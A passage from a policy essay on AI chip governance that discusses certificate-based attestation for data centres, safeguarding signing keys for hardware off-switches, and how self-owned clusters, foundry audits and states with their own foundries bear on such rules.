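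Such a rule would need a fair way for chip makers to obtain certificates. If data centres accepted only certificates from Nvidia, AMD and a few others, a start-up with an open design would be shut out even if its chip had every required feature. An independent body could review the start-up's RTL and test records, inspect sample chips and then certify its keys, but that would take time and money, and small companies have the least of both. The rule would also need to exempt chips too old to have attestation or set a date by which owners had to retire them.

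A certificate is also only as reliable as its issuer. If a thief obtained a signing key, chips with no governance feature could appear to comply. Petrie recommends protecting the keys that authorise his off-switches by requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key, and by using different keys for different batches so that a stolen key affects fewer chips. The same precautions would suit a certification body.

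Parts of this system already exist, since the H100 has built-in keys and can attest to its state. The missing parts are mostly institutional: agreement on what a chip has to prove, someone to certify smaller makers' chips, and a legal duty or commercial reason for data centres to check.

### Owners who need no outside recognition

An acceptance rule does not reach an owner who doesn't need anyone else to accept the chip. A company or military laboratory that runs a freely downloadable model on its own accelerators, in its own building and over its own switches, doesn't need a certificate.

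How much this matters depends on the scale. A small expert team might build a modest inference chip that needs little from outsiders once it exists, so an acceptance rule would often not affect it. Frontier training needs a large site, a lot of power and thousands of linked chips. Few builders could assemble these without a commercial data centre, investor or supplier that could insist on attestation.

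Most private owners would also need a foundry, which sees the layout before it makes the chip. The US already has a Foundry Due Diligence Rule, although a July letter to Commerce on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) says a related loophole remains open. A government could go further and have foundries ask for an independent audit of any large AI chip before making it. That check would work however the designer obtained the RTL.

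A state with its own advanced foundry could also avoid this check. It could use a design by its own engineers, one written by AI agents, or the XiangShan core, all without a certificate. Other governments would have to rely on export controls on chipmaking equipment, intelligence about large data centres, or a treaty in which the state agreed to inspections.
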